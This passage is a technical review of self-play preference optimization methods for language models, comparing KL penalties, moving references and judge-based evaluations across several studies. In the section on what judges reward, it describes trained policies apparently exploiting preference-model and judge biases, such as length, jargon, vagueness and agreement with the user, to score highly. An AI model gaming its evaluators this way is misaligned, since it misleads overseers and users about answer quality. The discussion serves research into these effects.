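PairRM's comparisons also show that SPPO had not reached its target. The SPPO model lost to the penalized one 57% of the time, so its exploitability under PairRM's preferences was at least 7 percentage points on those prompts, whereas at the equilibrium it would be zero. The experiment is evidence against stopping SPPO after three rounds with its default settings. It is much weaker evidence about the exact equilibrium of P̂, because neither model had reached it.

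### A larger preference model

If the penalty compensates for errors in P̂, it should matter less when P̂ is more accurate. *RSPO* tests this once, by training LLaMA-3-8B with GPM-8B, a preference model about twenty times as large as PairRM. The reported improvement was only 0.44 points, apparently the penalized version's lead over SPPO, compared with a lead of 4.9 points when both used PairRM. SPPO with GPM-8B did about as well as the penalized version with PairRM.

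Both sides of the dispute would predict this result. Researchers who see the penalty as a safeguard would say that a better preference model makes it less necessary, and those who see it as a bias would add that preference models will eventually improve enough to make it unnecessary. The result also fits the noisy-updates explanation, because a stronger preference model probably gives more consistent labels. However, this is a single comparison on one base model, and GPM-8B may differ from PairRM in more than accuracy.

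*RSPO* presents the same result as a saving in parameters, since LLaMA-3-8B and PairRM together have about 8.5 billion, compared with 16 billion for LLaMA-3-8B and GPM-8B. The saving matters only during training, because the finished policy runs without the preference model.

### Different penalties and the variety of responses

Researchers often call the KL penalty in this dispute *reverse KL*. *Forward KL* swaps the two policies, averaging log(μ/π) over responses from the reference policy μ, so it mainly penalizes a policy π for rarely producing responses that are common under μ. *RSPO* tested both, along with the chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds.

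The next table gives results for Mistral-7B. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety.

| Penalty | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8% | 28.5% | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 26.7% | 30.0% | 0.745 | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 25.5% | 34.2% | 0.747 | 0.691 |
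| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2% | 35.4% | 0.747 | 0.714 |

Chi-squared did only slightly better than no penalty, which is disappointing given the theory. But this was not a fair test of Huang and colleagues' combined penalty, because the researchers used chi-squared without KL. They also clipped the chi-squared term at 10 to keep training stable. Clipping weakens the term for responses that have become much more likely than under μ, which are the responses for which the theory favours chi-squared.

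On Mistral, forward KL shortened the responses but lowered the raw win rate. On LLaMA-3-8B, its length-controlled win rates at two strengths were 36.8% and 36.6%, both below the 38.8% for SPPO, which has no penalty. Combining forward and reverse KL worked best on Mistral, but on LLaMA it scored 41.8%, below the 43.7% for reverse KL alone. Whether a penalty helps therefore depends on which one a developer uses, and the best choice differed between two models of similar size.

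The greater variety under reverse KL is partly consistent with the theory, since a regularized equilibrium keeps some probability on everything μ produces, while an exact equilibrium may not. *RSPO* argues that reverse KL preserves variety when μ produces several kinds of good answer. But a pull toward a fixed policy doesn't obviously explain why variety kept increasing each round, when the policy was presumably moving away from μ.

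In a small artificial example in the same paper, SPPO settled on one point in a region of equally good answers, while a version with a forward KL penalty toward a uniform reference spread out over the region. Win rates can't distinguish the two policies, because any mixture of equally good answers is an exact equilibrium. Someone who wants varied answers, such as for creative writing, would have a reason to use the penalty even with perfect preferences.

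### Moving references on language models

Wang and colleagues tested their moving-reference method on safety first. They trained Gemma-2B for three rounds with a preference model of the same size and scored its answers with a separate cost model, where lower scores mean safer answers. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the score fell from 6.4 for the starting model to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 in successive rounds. GPT-4o, instructed to prioritize harmlessness, preferred the final model in 79.5% of comparisons and the starting model in 9.6%, and the rest were ties. These percentages are consistent with a set of 83 questions, so they are fairly imprecise.

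In the ablation most relevant to the choice of target, a moving reference did better than a fixed one. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the difference between the exact and the regularized equilibrium. But over a few rounds, a moving reference acts much like a fixed one with a weaker penalty. The ablation doesn't include a fixed reference with a weaker penalty, which might have done just as well.

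The evaluation also favors a policy that moves far from μ. The starting model was trained to follow instructions on Alpaca, a general dataset, and gave many unsafe answers. Staying near a reference policy has little value when that policy does poorly on what the evaluation measures. It may have more value for a developer whose reference model is already safe and who wants to make it more helpful.

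In a second version of the method, Wang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. They describe the two versions as theoretically equivalent, but after three rounds the second scored only −4.8, compared with −11.4 for the first. The two runs had different penalty strengths, 0.02 and 0.2, because the penalty enters the update differently. Still, a change that should not affect the target made a large difference to the result, so when an ablation does change the target, the new target may not explain all of the difference in results.

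They then trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on general prompts. The average score on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a collection of tests with verifiable answers, rose from 33.2 to 34.0. Instruction following improved by 1.3 points, while the score on one test of multi-step reasoning fell by 1.5. These tests avoid judges' bias toward long answers, but the overall change is small, and preference fine-tuning is not mainly meant to improve these scores.

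On MixEval-Hard, a harder benchmark that combines real users' questions with existing tests, the method beat PPO and iterative DPO. PPO is the usual algorithm for RLHF with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, but the moving reference may not explain the win, because the comparison also changes the algorithm and the learned preferences. Both baselines learned from a reward model rather than a preference model, and the researchers ran PPO mostly with its default settings.

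COMAL, the other method with a moving reference, also beat its competitors. Liu and colleagues report win rates against every other method they tested of above 60.2% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and above 56.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. We would hope for such results from a policy near an exact equilibrium, but they don't establish that the policy is near one, because the equilibrium guarantee covers every possible opponent, including those trained specifically to beat the finished policy.

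### When the preference model is also the judge

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma-2-2B model to compare responses and treated its preferences as the ground truth, so there was no difference between true and learned preferences. The same model supplied the training signal and judged the results. This setup is good for testing how well each method plays the game, but it can't show whether people would like the answers.

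Their theory covers both the regularized and unregularized games, but their language-model experiment uses the regularized one. They left out SPPO because it was not designed for that game, but included Wang and colleagues' method, which aims at the exact equilibrium. The policies started from Gemma-2-2B and trained for ten epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, they kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against μ, and the table gives the range across these checkpoints. Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, appears in two implementations.

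| Method | Target | Win rate against μ | Win rate against Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Regularized | 76.9–77.4% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Exact | 70.2–71.9% | |
| Nash-MD, new implementation | Regularized | 72.8–72.9% | 46.4–49.2% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradients | Regularized | 55.1–55.2% | 31.1–33.2% |

This experiment should favor the exact equilibrium. The judge's preferences define the game, so a policy at the exact equilibrium could not lose to any other policy. Yet Wang and colleagues' method narrowly lost to a method that aims at the regularized equilibrium, so it must have stopped short of the exact one. The weaker of its two checkpoints had an exploitability of at least 3 percentage points.

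The two versions of Nash-MD show how much implementation can matter. Both aim at the regularized equilibrium, but the new one beat the other about 70% of the time, a far larger difference than that between the best methods with different targets. Zhou and colleagues replaced an inner optimization problem, which a network can only solve approximately, with a loss whose gradient gives the intended update directly. A researcher comparing targets would have to hold such details constant.

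They also describe the results as non-transitive, because Wang and colleagues' method beats Nash-MD directly but beats μ less often than Nash-MD does. Both methods beat μ, so the results don't form a cycle. Average win rates can show this pattern even when preferences between individual responses follow the Bradley–Terry model, for instance if the quality of one policy's responses varies more than the other's.

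### A moving penalty on top of a fixed one

Tiapkin and colleagues target the regularized equilibrium and use the moving penalty only to stabilize training, so their experiment tests something different from Wang and colleagues' ablation. They trained Gemma-3-4B with a preference model based on Gemma-2-2B and used Gemma-3-27B as a separate judge. Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, replaces the separate stages with a reference that gradually follows the current policy.

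Nash Prox beat the model it started from 94.3% of the time, online DPO 53.4% of the time, and online IPO (a self-play method with only the fixed penalty) 56.3% of the time. The margins of error were about 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence. Nash-MD and Zhou and colleagues' method were too slow to include, because each configuration would have taken an estimated thousand GPU-hours or so.

Here the researchers tuned every method, including the baselines, over learning rates and fixed-penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The best strength was 0.01 for online IPO and 0.001 for Nash Prox, which also had a moving penalty of 0.01. The two methods therefore targeted different regularized equilibria, and Nash Prox, which performed better, targeted the one closer to an exact equilibrium.

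This gives some support to the view that the fixed penalty is useful partly because it stabilizes training. Once a moving penalty provided that stability, the search selected the weakest fixed penalty available, and an even weaker one might have done better. However, the search selected settings by their win rate against the starting model, which is also μ. This criterion tends to favor policies that have moved away from μ, and it wouldn't reflect any loss in qualities that don't affect the judge's choices.

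The reported win rates also leave out many comparisons. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the judge's choice changed with the order. This removed about 40% of the pairs on average. If that average holds for Nash Prox against online IPO, Nash Prox won about 34% of all comparisons and lost about 26%, and the judge's choice depended on the order in the rest.

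### Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment

The earliest language-model results in this literature concern a related choice: which opponent to train against. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text against an opponent that mixed the current policy with the reference policy. A mixture weight of 0 means pure self-play, and a weight of 1 means training against the reference policy alone. With another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, models trained with weights from 0.125 to 0.375 beat those trained with a weight of 0 or 1.

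The experiment varied the opponent but kept the KL penalty in every version. It therefore can't show how a model without the penalty would have done, or whether staying near μ helps.

Mixing μ into the opponent also changes the target. If such a run converges, the policy is the best reply, under the KL penalty, to a mixture of itself and μ instead of to itself alone. So the most successful versions were trained toward neither the regularized nor the unregularized Nash equilibrium, and their success suggests that mixing μ into the opponent improves training in practice.

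The poor result at a weight of 1 resembles one from Wang and colleagues' safety experiment. When they trained without self-play on the same number of prompts, the cost score reached only −4.2, and they concluded that the policy had overfitted to its opponent. Learning to beat one fixed opponent doesn't necessarily make a policy hard for others to beat.

### What the judges reward

All these comparisons use models as judges, except the benchmarks with verifiable answers. *RSPO*'s results show how misleading this can be. Its best Mistral-7B model has a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than Claude 3 Opus, a much larger and more capable model (38.3% against 29.1%). Correcting for length reverses the order, to 35.4% and 40.5%, but still leaves the Mistral model level with the first version of GPT-4, at 35.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 60,000 prompts had almost certainly not become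 as good as GPT-4. It had probably learned to write in a way that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rates highly.

A length correction removes only one such preference. PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo may both overrate jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, as did many of the models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. If so, a policy can score well with the judge by exploiting the preference model's errors. This would hide the harm that the KL penalty is supposed to prevent and make weak penalties look better than they are. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with P3O had the same limitation, and the ranking of methods changed with the instructions to the judge.

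The bias could also favor staying close to μ. If a judge prefers the reference policy's style, it will rate policies near μ higher than people would. This could happen in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment, where the policy, the preference model and the judge all come from the Gemma family. The direction of the error is hard to guess without human ratings of the same answers.

### The missing experiment

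None of these studies used human judges to evaluate policies trained at several values of τ. Such a test would vary only τ, including τ = 0, and keep the algorithm, reference policy and preference model fixed. Each run would have to continue until the policy stopped changing, and each value of τ would need its own tuned learning rate.

The two sides predict different results. If P̂ is accurate enough, the human win rate should keep rising as τ falls to zero. If the penalty is a safeguard, the human win rate should peak at some positive τ and then fall as τ decreases further, while the win rate according to P̂ keeps rising. Repeating the test with a small and a large preference model would show whether the best τ falls as P̂ improves, as the comparison between PairRM and GPM-8B suggests.

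Collecting enough human judgments would be feasible, since about 2,400 independent comparisons can measure a win rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Many of the differences above are only 3 to 7 points, so a much smaller test could easily miss them.

Checking that a run has reached its target is harder. In an artificial game, researchers can compute the best opponent exactly. For a language model, they would have to train a new opponent against the finished policy and measure how often it wins according to P̂. If the opponent wins much more than half the time, the policy is not an exact equilibrium of P̂. If they find no such opponent, that is weaker evidence that the policy is an equilibrium, because a better training run might still produce one.

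Even the results of a well-designed test might not apply to larger models. The policies in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the preference models are no larger. A more capable policy may find errors in P̂ that these policies did not, which would strengthen the case for a penalty, but a more capable preference model may make fewer errors.
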